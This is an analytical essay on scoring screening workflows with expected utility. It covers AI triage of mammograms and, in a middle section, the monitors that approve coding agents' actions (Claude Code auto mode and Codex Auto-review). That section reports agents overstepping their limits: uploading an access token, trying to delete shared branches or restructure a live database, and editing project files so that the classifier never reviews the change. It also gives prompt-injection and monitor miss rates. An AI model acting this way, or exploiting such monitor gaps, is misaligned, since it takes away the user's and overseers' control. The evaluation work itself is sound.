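The 72.1% is weaker evidence for the software than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on how often one woman's mammogram is drawn. Each resample draws 26,540 mammograms at random from the original set and can draw the same one more than once. The mammogram with the lost cancer is absent from about 37% of resamples, and the software always comes out ahead in those. It appears exactly once in another 37%, where about 189 avoided false alarms usually outweigh it. In the remaining 26% it appears at least twice, and the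 software would need at least 324 avoided false alarms. This gives an expected figure of about 73%. The same reasoning explains why the software is more likely to come out ahead with 20% cleared than with 10%, although its score is lower. With 10% cleared, it comes out ahead only if the lost cancer is absent. With 20% cleared, two cancers are lost, but 222 avoided false alarms are enough to outweigh one of them.

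One lost cancer is too few to tell whether the true ratio of avoided false alarms to lost cancers is above 162. The usual 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so 189 avoided false alarms are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 34 to several thousand. If the true ratio were 189, distinguishing it reliably from 162 would take about 140 lost cancers, from some 3.7 million mammograms.

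The confidence intervals in the table are a poor guide to significance because most of their width comes from which 191 cancers were in the sample, which affects both workflows alike. Fan and colleagues note that the lower end of the software's interval, 0.806, is below the radiologists' score of 0.850. If the lower end had to exceed that score, even software that lost no cancers would have had to avoid roughly three-quarters of the false alarms. The bootstrap comparison is fairer because it scores both workflows on the same resampled women. The difference is still not significant, since 72.1% is well short of any usual standard of proof.

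A larger American dataset gives a steadier picture. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, analysed 114,229 mammograms from one centre in San Francisco, 864 of them with cancer. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. They don't calculate expected utility, but their counts are enough to find the ratio:

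| Share cleared | Cancers lost | False alarms avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 2 | 593 | 297 |
| 21.1% | 11 | 1,345 | 122 |
| 29.4% | 18 | 1,932 | 107 |
| 36.0% | 30 | 2,444 | 81 |
| 74.6% | 141 | 5,803 | 41 |

With a relative utility of 162, clearing a tenth of the mammograms helps, but the ratio of 297 is based on only two lost cancers. Clearing a fifth does harm, and that result is less fragile than the corresponding one in Yala's data because it is based on 11 lost cancers.

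The ratios in these tables compare each threshold with using no software, which isn't enough for choosing between thresholds. Going from 9.9% cleared to 21.1% misses nine more cancers and avoids 752 more false alarms, or only 84 false alarms avoided per additional cancer missed. For a clinic with a relative utility of 100, clearing 21.1% is better than using no software, since 122 is above 100, but clearing 9.9% is better still, since 84 is below 100. The best threshold is the last one before the ratio for the next step falls below the clinic's relative utility.

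### The Norwegian data

Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran commercial software on 122,969 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. Two radiologists had read each one independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus meeting decided whether to call the woman back. The software gave every examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score, and they calculated what would have happened if low scores had counted as negative.

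Fan and colleagues scored three of these scenarios. Unlike American practice, Norwegian practice uses double reading and has fewer callbacks, so they used a relative utility of 111, estimated from older European data. The study doesn't report specificity, so they used the second version of the score.

| Share cleared | Women called back | Cancers found | Score per 1,000 (95% interval) | Chance that utility is higher |
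|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,896 | 752 | 5.83 (5.40–6.27) | – |
| 50% | 3,201 | 735 | 5.74 (5.31–6.17) | 0.18% |
| 70% | 2,564 | 719 | 5.66 (5.24–6.08) | 0% |
| 90% | 1,437 | 653 | 5.21 (4.81–5.60) | 0% |

Fan and colleagues label these scenarios as clearing 30%, 50% and 70% of patients, but under Larsen and colleagues' definitions they clear 50%, 70% and 90%. The software therefore removed more work for each loss of utility than the reanalysis suggests.

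The break-even ratio can change a lot when it is computed from the rounded published rates instead of the raw counts. With half the examinations cleared, callbacks fall by 695, of which 17 are cancers and 678 are false alarms, a ratio of 40. The published rates would give 59, because the rounded detection rate falls from 0.61% to 0.60%, which corresponds to 12 cancers instead of 17. For the other two scenarios, the counts give ratios of 39 and 24, and the rounded rates give 36 and 24. All of these ratios are far below 111.

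The conclusion that these data show no significant improvement is therefore too mild, because they show a loss at a relative utility of 111. The 95% intervals for no software and for 50% of cases cleared overlap almost completely, but the software raised expected utility in only 0.18% of resamples. With 17 lost cancers instead of one, chance variation between resamples rarely reverses the result.

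Larsen and colleagues were more optimistic. They tested eleven scenarios, including some in which the software replaced one of the two radiologists or decided how many radiologists should read an image, and they describe seven as promising because callbacks fell without a substantial drop in detection. By the break-even rule, none of the eleven is an improvement. In ten of them, the ratio is between 10 and 46. In the best of these, the software clears nobody and sends the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations to one radiologist instead of two. In the eleventh, the software alone chooses 3,896 women to call back, the same number as the radiologists did, and finds 197 fewer cancers.

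In the Norwegian data, cancers with low software scores tended to have less dangerous features than those with high scores. Missing the cancers that the software clears may therefore do less harm than missing an average cancer, but the formula counts all missed cancers equally. The 50% scenario would break even if each of the 17 lost cancers mattered about 36% as much as an average one.

### What a percentage drop means

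Fan and colleagues describe the losses as small percentages of the score, which is zero when the clinic calls nobody back. A 10% drop therefore means the clinic loses a tenth of what it gains by reading mammograms. It doesn't mean total expected utility falls by 10%, because that percentage would depend on where the scale of values starts. In the invented example, the clinic's total utility was −43,747 points. Adding 1,000 points to the value of every outcome would make that total positive and change any percentage calculated from it, without affecting any decision.

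For the US study, the paper states that the drop is "only 5%" when the software clears 30% of patients, but its table shows a drop from 0.850 to 0.835, which is 1.8%. A 5% drop would fall between the rows for 40% and 50% of patients cleared. The figure of about 10% for the most aggressive Norwegian scenario is correct, although that scenario clears 90% of examinations, not 70%.

Small percentages can still represent many patients. In the 30% row, the software misses five more cancers, worth 810 points, and avoids 354 false alarms, worth 354 points. The net loss of 456 points equals nearly three missed cancers among 26,540 mammograms. Fan and colleagues put American screening at about 40 million mammograms a year, and at that volume the same rate of loss would equal about 4,200 missed cancers a year.

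They suggest that the time radiologists save might compensate for a small loss. The score doesn't include reading time. Clearing 30% in the US study saves 7,962 readings but loses those 456 points, so the trade is worthwhile if sparing radiologists 17 readings is at least as valuable as sparing one healthy woman a callback. If 50% are cleared, sparing them about eight readings would have to be that valuable.

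The Norwegian programme saves many more readings for each point lost because two radiologists read every image. Clearing half the examinations saves about 123,000 readings and loses 1,209 points, or one point for roughly every 100 readings saved. Larsen and colleagues warn, however, that workload falls by a smaller percentage than the number of readings, since the images left for the radiologists are harder and take longer to read.

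### Can an evaluator avoid choosing a weight?

Bernstein and colleagues object that relative utilities are hard to define and to justify economically or ethically. They propose choosing a threshold at which the workflow misses no more cancers than ordinary reading does, assuming that radiologists will do better on the images that remain. When the software clears 36% of images, it misses 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, and the remaining images include 129 that radiologists had missed. If radiologists now caught 30% of those 129, they would find about 39, more than the 30 lost. The 30% catch rate is an illustration, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that the real figure is unknown.

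This rule implies an infinite relative utility, because under it no number of avoided false alarms could justify one extra missed cancer. Some clinics may want such a rule, but it is a stronger value judgement than a relative utility of 162.

The other threshold maximises the sum of the software's sensitivity and specificity, a common criterion called Youden's J. Weighting the two measures equally sets the relative utility at the number of healthy women per cancer, about 131 in these data. The criterion is also calculated from the software's results alone, without the radiologists' decisions. The chosen threshold clears 84,997 healthy women, but the radiologists had already cleared 79,194 of them, so the workflow avoids only 5,803 false alarms while losing 141 cancers. That is about 41 false alarms avoided per cancer lost, far below the 131 that the criterion implies.

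Expected utility does account for cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway, although Bernstein and colleagues also say that Fan's team ignore them. When the software clears 36% of cases, it clears 49 cancers, but radiologists had missed 19 of them. Those 19 are missed in both workflows, so they cancel in the comparison, leaving the 30 that Bernstein's team count. Bernstein's team are right that the method takes no account of radiologists changing how they read.

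### When the simulated score is a lower bound

Radiologists would probably call back a larger share of the women whose images they still read, because cancer is more common among those images. In the San Francisco data, when the software clears three-quarters of the images, the share with cancer rises from 0.76% of all images to 2.2% of those still read.

Fan and colleagues argue that the simulated score is still useful because it is a lower bound. They use the ROC curve of the combined workflow, which Mastrianni and colleagues later analysed. The simulation gives the point on that curve where radiologists keep their old threshold. If they then adjust it to get better results, they move along the curve to a point with higher expected utility. A simulated score above the radiologists' own would therefore show that the software helps, but a score below it wouldn't prove that the software does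 harm.

The argument depends on only the threshold changing. If radiologists become less attentive because they trust the software, or tire from reading only difficult images, they are no longer on the same curve and the simulated point sets no limit. The correlation between the radiologist's ratings and the software's must also stay the same, because it affects the shape of the curve.

The second condition is that radiologists move in the right direction and not too far, judged by the relative utility that the evaluator used. Suppose that American radiologists working with the software find three more cancers, worth 162 points each, or 486 in total. The workflow ends up above its simulated score if they raise 400 extra false alarms to find them, but below it if they raise 600. Bernstein and colleagues expect both more detected cancers and more unnecessary callbacks, but the extra cancers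 detected may not outweigh the extra callbacks.

A modest improvement by the radiologists would have reversed the Norwegian result. With half the examinations cleared, 45 women whose cancers appeared only later would still have gone to a consensus meeting. If the radiologists had recognised 11 of those cancers without raising more false alarms, the workflow would have done better than ordinary double reading. If they had recognised 20, it would have done slightly better even with 1,000 extra false alarms.

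## What do monitors that approve AI agents' actions report, and can it be scored?

Fan and colleagues could score the mammography studies because each study recorded, for a single group of women, whom the clinic called back and who had cancer. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a coding agent with a monitor that approves actions in place of the user, and both have published error rates for their monitors. But both companies measure false alarms on one set of actions and misses on another, so their figures can't be used in the formula.

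### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most subscriptions in August. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default on every plan. An action that the agent proposes goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules let some actions go ahead without review, mainly reading files and editing files inside the project folder. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
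2. A classifier gives a quick yes or no on whether to block each remaining action. These are mostly shell commands and network requests. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
3. If the answer is yes, the same model considers the action again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After too many blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

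The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can mislead the classifier. Much of the classifier's task is to work out what the user authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

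Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so by the subset proof, adding it can't increase the number of dangerous actions caught or harmless ones blocked. The second stage released about 810 of the roughly 850 real calls the first stage flagged, and about one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

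The value of the second stage depends on how rare dangerous actions are. It lowers the false-positive rate by 8.1 percentage points and sensitivity by 10.4. With Q harmless actions per dangerous one, it avoids about 0.78 × Q false alarms for each extra miss. That is about 780 if one action in a thousand is dangerous, and about 78 if one in a hundred is. An evaluator with a relative utility of 200 would keep the second stage if one action in a thousand is dangerous, but not if one in a hundred is. Anthropic doesn't publish Q, and the calculation holds only if the 52 dangerous actions are typical of those in real traffic.

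The March figures describe a classifier running on the model Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers do the checking. In March, if no user was present, the software ended the run after too many blocks, but now the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. Claude Code also refuses an action when the classifier returns no verdict, so some refusals in today's traffic are technical failures.

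### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit files in certain folders and run local commands but can't use the network. It has to request approval to do anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests instead of the user. This agent weighs the user's intent, the surrounding system, a security policy and the action's likely effects. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

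Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workflow with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox and requested approval for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, and they give three results on test cases:

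| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. The 99.3% covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mainly because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the apparent misses are labeling errors.

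The MonitoringBench figure has a different unit, the whole run, which counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even a harmless one. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 0.9% of requests, as the real sample suggests, a run with 50 requests has a 36% chance of at least one rejection even if the reviewer can't recognise danger at all.

The reviewer in these tests ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before August 2026, so these results may not describe the current version.

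### Which step is the biopsy?

The steps correspond roughly to those in breast screening:

| Breast screening | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Software clears some cases | Fixed rules, then the first stage | Sandbox boundary |
| A reader examines the rest | Second stage | Reviewing agent |
| The clinic calls the woman back | Block | Denial |
| A biopsy establishes the truth | No routine step | No routine step |

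The match is loose in the first row because screening software looks at every mammogram before clearing it, whereas Claude Code's rules clear a file edit without any model checking what it changes. The sandbox also clears actions by type, on the assumption that they can do little damage inside it.

In both products the reader is a model, so a denial usually takes effect without human review. When the user does see a request, their answer is another reader's opinion. The user is well informed about what they wanted but may not know what the command would do.

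A test that did for agents what biopsy does for mammography would have to establish both what a command does and whether the user wanted that. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that addresses the first. Caper takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

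Their example is a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. The same command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because a file in the project determines what the command does. Running the command in a snapshot of each project shows what it deletes, but somebody still has to decide whether the user wanted those files deleted.

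### Escalations measure workload

OpenAI's illustration yields several rates that are easy to confuse:

| Event | Per 10,000 actions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests approval | 720 | Escalation rate to the reviewing agent |
| The reviewer denies the request | 7 | Positive rate |
| The agent stops and asks the user | 3 | Escalation rate to a human |
| The reviewer denies a request that was truly dangerous | Not reported | Detection rate |

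The first rate determines how much computing the reviewer needs, and the third determines how often it interrupts the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 requests, and OpenAI's claim that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often comes from this comparison.

The utility score, D − R / (1 + U), uses only the fourth rate (D) and the second (R), so the 720 requests don't affect it. With a relative utility, U, of 100, the score is 0.93 per 10,000 actions if one of the seven denied requests was truly dangerous. If none was, the score is −0.07, slightly worse than having no reviewer, which scores zero.

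The escalation rate also depends on how a user sets up the sandbox. OpenAI advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder. Suppose this halves the 720 requests by removing only harmless ones that the reviewer would have approved. The escalation rate drops from 7.2% to 3.6% and the approval rate from 99.0% to 98.1%, but the reviewer denies the same seven requests and the score doesn't change.

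A count of blocks can't show a benefit either. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of safe calls, a session with 26 reviewed calls, all of them safe, has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Harmless by whose judgement?

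An evaluator has to know that a blocked action was harmless to call it a false alarm, but Anthropic doesn't describe anyone checking the 10,000 real calls. If Anthropic assumed they were all harmless, the 0.4% is just the share of all calls that were blocked, and some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct.

That presumption would be nearly right, since most coding work is routine, but the detection rate depends on the few exceptions. Anthropic's incident log includes some dangerous actions from its employees' sessions. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. If ten of the 40 blocks had stopped actions like these, the false-positive rate would fall only from 0.4% to 0.3%, but the detection rate would rise from zero to 0.1%.

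OpenAI used a different standard, the users' own decisions. Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so a denial counts against the reviewer even if the user was careless. Suppose the reviewer denied nine of 1,000 requests. If five of those nine were dangerous commands that users should not have approved, only four of the denials were mistakes, but the approval rate would still be 99.1%. A reviewer that approved all 1,000 would score 100% but would be worse in practice, because it would let the five dangerous commands run.

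Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. Trębacz and colleagues list fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons that users approve commands without understanding them. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, few of the 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command. Some mammography studies take the shortcut of treating radiologists' findings as the truth. Treating users' past approvals as the truth takes the same shortcut, but users are much less attentive than radiologists.

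OpenAI also tracks how often users override the reviewer, and Claude Code lets users approve an action that the classifier has blocked. An override suggests that the block was a false alarm, and it is better evidence than a cursory approval because it takes deliberate effort. A user who doesn't override may have agreed with the block, or may have let the agent find another way to do the task.

### Misses on selected cases

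Both companies measure misses on cases chosen or written for the purpose, because dangerous actions are too rare in ordinary traffic. Anthropic's 52 real cases are the closest to ordinary use. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, just as a study of screen-detected cancers leaves out the tumours that radiologists overlooked.

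The sample is also small. The 17% miss rate is nine of the 52 cases, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and compare classifier designs, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

There are more synthetic cases, but the people who wrote them decided how obvious each danger would be. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on a later set of synthetic attacks isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

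Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly. It tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against each model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These figures measure the agent and the monitor together. Without a monitor, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut the success rate by about two-thirds, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

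The missing detection rate is sensitivity multiplied by prevalence, so it can't be calculated from these miss rates alone. If auto mode catches 83% of dangerous actions and one call in a thousand is dangerous, it stops about 83 dangerous calls in every 100,000. If only one call in 100,000 is dangerous, which is also compatible with the published figures, it stops fewer than one.

### An independent test that found 81% missed

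Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named a single item, while others were as vague as a remark that an old job "could use attention". For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

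The agent attempted 253 changes. A second model compared each one with the list of authorised items, and a human who rechecked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Every action has a label, whether or not auto mode blocked it, so the whole four-cell table is available:

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Share of unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
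| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% |
| Never reviewed (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |

The 93 actions that never reached the classifier, 36.8% of the total, were edits to files in the project folder. The test systems kept their lists of jobs and stored objects in such files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list instead. Anthropic exempts project files because developers can review and undo changes to them with version control, but version control helps less when a file controls a live system. The exemption still applies, except to certain protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.

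On the actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Auto mode did better on the job-cancellation tasks, where it blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones. It missed the largest share of unsafe actions in the tasks to remove stored files, where it blocked only 6 of 84. Of the 78 it missed, 49 were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. False alarms were most common on service restarts, where it blocked 13 of 40 safe actions. This was partly because the agent retried blocked commands and every retry counted as a new action. Even so, the agent completed 59.4% of the restart tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 43.8% without a monitor.

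Miss rates of 17% and 81% can both be correct because, as Ji and colleagues say, they describe different workloads. Sensitivity depends on which dangerous actions are in the test, just as software that finds most large tumours may miss most small ones. Anthropic's test used actions that had seemed dangerous to a human. In Ji and colleagues' test, an unsafe command could look exactly like a safe one except for the name of the job, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool outputs that might show whose job it is. About a third of the unsafe actions in their test also bypassed the classifier.

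Auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use depends on the mix of dangerous actions. If a quarter of real dangerous actions resembled Ji and colleagues' cases and the rest resembled Anthropic's, auto mode would miss about 33% of them. Nobody has published the actual proportions.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but calls a harmless tool. A monitor that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart, so it should block both at the same rate. Six existing approval systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. One of the six was auto mode, with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier. Caper, which observes what the command does, allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one of the 102 safe twins.

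The gap was smaller on a second benchmark of 682 tasks, where harm was more often visible in the command itself. With the six systems, 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.7% with Caper. These rates can be lower than a monitor's miss rate because the agent doesn't attempt the dangerous step every time.

### What a utility score still needs

Ji and colleagues' counts are complete enough to score. Compared with letting every action run, auto mode stopped 27 unsafe actions at the price of 22 false alarms, so it comes out ahead at any relative utility above 0.81. But 56% of the actions in their test were unsafe. If the same error rates held where one action in a thousand was unsafe, there would be about 1,040 false alarms for each unsafe action stopped. A score for either product in ordinary use would need:

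- An exchange rate between a missed dangerous action and a false alarm. Neither company publishes one.
- Labels on flagged real traffic. Somebody would have to establish whether each blocked action was dangerous and unwanted. The published samples contain only about 40 blocks at Anthropic and seven at OpenAI, so the work would be modest, but a reliable detection rate would need many more.
- A comparison workflow on the same actions. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement on running without checks, and arguably a step back from careful manual approval. Ji and colleagues made the first comparison by running the same 128 requests without a monitor. The agent completed 38 of them safely without auto mode and 42 with it.

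## How much worse is a miss than a false alarm, and who decides?

The relative utility of 162 for American breast screening comes from radiologists' behaviour. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, assumed that radiologists already call back the right number of women, then worked out how much worse a missed cancer must be than a false alarm for that number to be right.

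### Inferring the weight from callbacks

Suppose a radiologist becomes slightly more cautious and calls back more women, nearly all of them healthy but a few with cancer. If the old threshold was the best one, the benefit of finding the extra cancers must equal the harm of the extra false alarms, because otherwise moving the threshold would improve the overall outcome. The relative utility is therefore the number of healthy women per cancer among the extra callbacks.

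On an ROC plot, this number depends on the slope of the radiologist's curve:

1. A slightly lower threshold raises sensitivity by a small amount, a, and the false-positive rate by a small amount, b. The slope is a / b.
2. With prevalence p and relative utility U, the gain is p × a × U and the cost is (1 − p) × b.
3. At the best threshold these are equal, so U = Q / slope, where Q is again the number of healthy people per diseased person.

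Abbey and colleagues used data from a large American trial of digital mammography, in which 0.59% of women had cancer within a year. That makes Q about 168, so a relative utility of 162 corresponds to a slope of about 1.04.

The extra callbacks are much less likely to find cancer than the average one. In the table of 100,000 women, radiologists raised about ten false alarms for each cancer they caught. But if 162 is right, the woman with the least suspicious mammogram among those called back has only a 1 in 163 chance of cancer.

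The slope is hard to measure because several smooth curves can pass close to the same data points and still have different slopes at the radiologist's own point. Abbey and colleagues got estimates from 66 to 227, depending on the rating scale, the length of follow-up, the statistical model and how much of the curve they fitted. They argue for one set of choices, which gives 162 with an uncertainty of 14%, not including uncertainty about the choice of method.

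### Two Dutch curves give different answers

Fan and colleagues had no such estimate for European double reading. They took points relating callbacks to detected cancers from a 2005 Dutch study by Otten and colleagues, drew a smooth curve through them, and measured its slope where 3.2% of women are called back, the Norwegian rate. On such a plot, the slope at the best threshold is 1 / (1 + U). They got a U of 111, which means that detecting one more cancer would take 112 more callbacks at that rate.

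Otten's team had radiologists read old film mammograms in a laboratory. A newer study collected the same kind of data during ordinary work. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, asked 21 Dutch radiologists to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked by swiping along a scale on a tablet. The radiologists made 40,829 usable readings and judged 2.26% of them abnormal. From the ratings, the researchers estimated how many cancers a radiologist would detect with a different threshold. The last two columns follow from their estimates:

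| Change in share judged abnormal | Change in cancers detected per 1,000 readings | Abnormal readings per cancer gained or lost | Implied relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −0.65 | 15 | 14 |
| −0.5 points | −0.27 | 19 | 18 |
| +0.5 points | +0.14 | 36 | 35 |
| +1 point | +0.29 | 34 | 33 |

If Dutch radiologists have chosen the best threshold, their relative utility is between about 18 and 35. The lower callback rate doesn't explain the difference from 111, because the last half-point in the table takes the rate to 3.26% and still implies a value of about 32.

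These figures describe single readers, but in Norway two radiologists and a consensus meeting make the decision. The gain of 0.14 cancers per 1,000 also amounts to only about six cancers in the whole dataset.

Switching from one curve to the other reverses the Norwegian result for two of the three scenarios. The scenarios that clear 50%, 70% and 90% of examinations avoid 40, 39 and 24 false alarms per lost cancer. At a relative utility of 111, all three do harm. At 35, clearing 50% or 70% is an improvement, and 70% is the better of the two. The loss that Fan and colleagues found therefore depends on a slope taken from film mammograms.

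### Is existing practice the best practice?

The method works only if radiologists have found the best threshold, and the Dutch screening programme gives reason to doubt that they have. Dutch radiologists used to call back about 1% of women. After Otten's study, they were advised to raise this to about 2%, and the programme's current target is below 2.5%. A relative utility inferred from their behaviour today therefore partly reflects the judgement of the people who set the target.

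Van der Waal and colleagues consider the present threshold appropriate because it lies just past the sharpest bend in the curve, where further callbacks start to find fewer cancers. But the bend can't show whether finding one more cancer is worth 35 more callbacks, and they accept that the right range is ultimately "a matter of policy". They cite American studies that put the best callback rate at 12–14% and at 7–9%, and a reply arguing for 3–4% at one centre.

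If patients sue over missed cancers more often than over needless callbacks, radiologists may also protect themselves by calling back more women than is good for patients. The inferred relative utility would then be too high, and an evaluator who used it would reject software that helps patients.

A single figure also hides differences between patients. Fan and colleagues note that 162 does not account for breast density, lesion type or a woman's cancer risk, and they suggest a separate estimate for each subgroup. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how preferences vary in prostate cancer. A man with young children may want any lethal tumour found early, while an older man's doctor may be more worried about the biopsy.

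### The same score under another name

Medical statisticians have used almost the same score since Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They call it net benefit:

**net benefit = p × Se − (1 − p) × F × w**

Here Se is sensitivity and F is the false-positive rate, as before. The weight w is the lowest odds of disease at which a doctor would intervene. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the decision to treat a single patient. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a profit P, and treating one who doesn't brings a loss L. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease times P exceeds the probability of no disease times L. These two products are equal when the odds of disease are L / P, so w = L / P, which is one divided by the relative utility.

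When w is 1 / U, net benefit equals p × [Se − (Q / U) × F], which is the prevalence times the first version of the utility score. The second version equals net benefit times U / (1 + U). So for a given population and a given U, net benefit and both versions of the score rank workflows in the same order.

Net benefit is measured in true positives. At a relative utility of 162, the radiologists in the 100,000-woman table have a net benefit of 0.0059, so their work is worth as much as finding 594 cancers with no false alarms.

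Because of the link to odds, evaluators can also ask people directly what level of risk justifies acting. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold for a biopsy is a risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the relative utility is 9. The equivalent question in American breast screening is whether a woman with a 1 in 163 chance of cancer should be called back, which a patient can answer without knowing what an ROC curve is.

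### Plotting a range of weights

Decision curve analysis can compare workflows even when people disagree about how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm. The researcher plots each workflow's net benefit at every weight that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold, to see which is best at each. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range.

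Bernstein and colleagues published San Francisco counts that are detailed enough to do this. The table gives each workflow's gain over ordinary reading, measured in avoided false alarms, for four weights within the range that Abbey's team found. Each percentage in brackets is the lowest cancer risk at which calling a woman back is worthwhile.

| Share cleared | U = 66 (1.5%) | U = 100 (1.0%) | U = 162 (0.6%) | U = 227 (0.4%) |
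|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 461 | 393 | 269 | 139 |
| 21.1% | 619 | 245 | −437 | −1,152 |
| 29.4% | 744 | 132 | −984 | −2,154 |
| 36.0% | 464 | −556 | −2,416 | −4,366 |

Clearing a tenth of the mammograms is better than ordinary reading at all four relative utilities, although that result rests on only two lost cancers. The relative utility matters if a clinic wants to clear more. A clinic with a relative utility of 66 should clear 29.4%, but clearing that share at 162 would lose the equivalent of six cancers.

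Vickers and colleagues also disagree with the usual role of statistical significance. They argue that, under classical decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility even if the difference could be due to chance, and use confidence intervals to decide whether more research is needed. By that reasoning, a clinic that had to choose based on Yala's American study alone should have used the software, since it had a 72% chance of being better, whereas a regulator can instead wait for more data.

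### What is an unread mammogram worth?

Decision curve analysis can also include the radiologists' time, which the utility score leaves out. The evaluator asks how many patients it would be worth testing to find one case if the test were perfect. The "test harm" is one divided by that number, and the evaluator subtracts it from net benefit for each patient tested.

In the Norwegian data, the deficit of 1,209 false alarms from clearing half the examinations is spread over about 61,500 unread ones, so the software breaks even if each of these is worth 1/51 of a false alarm. (Fan and colleagues' table, with its rounded rates and its label of 30% cleared, would give about 10 lost cancers and 590 avoided false alarms per 100,000 examinations, and a break-even value of 1/58. The two inaccuracies nearly cancel.)

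| Share cleared | Deficit, in false alarms | Break-even value of an unread examination | Break-even value for the latest step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,209 | 1/51 | 1/51 |
| 70% | 2,364 | 1/36 | 1/21 |
| 90% | 8,629 | 1/13 | 1/4 |

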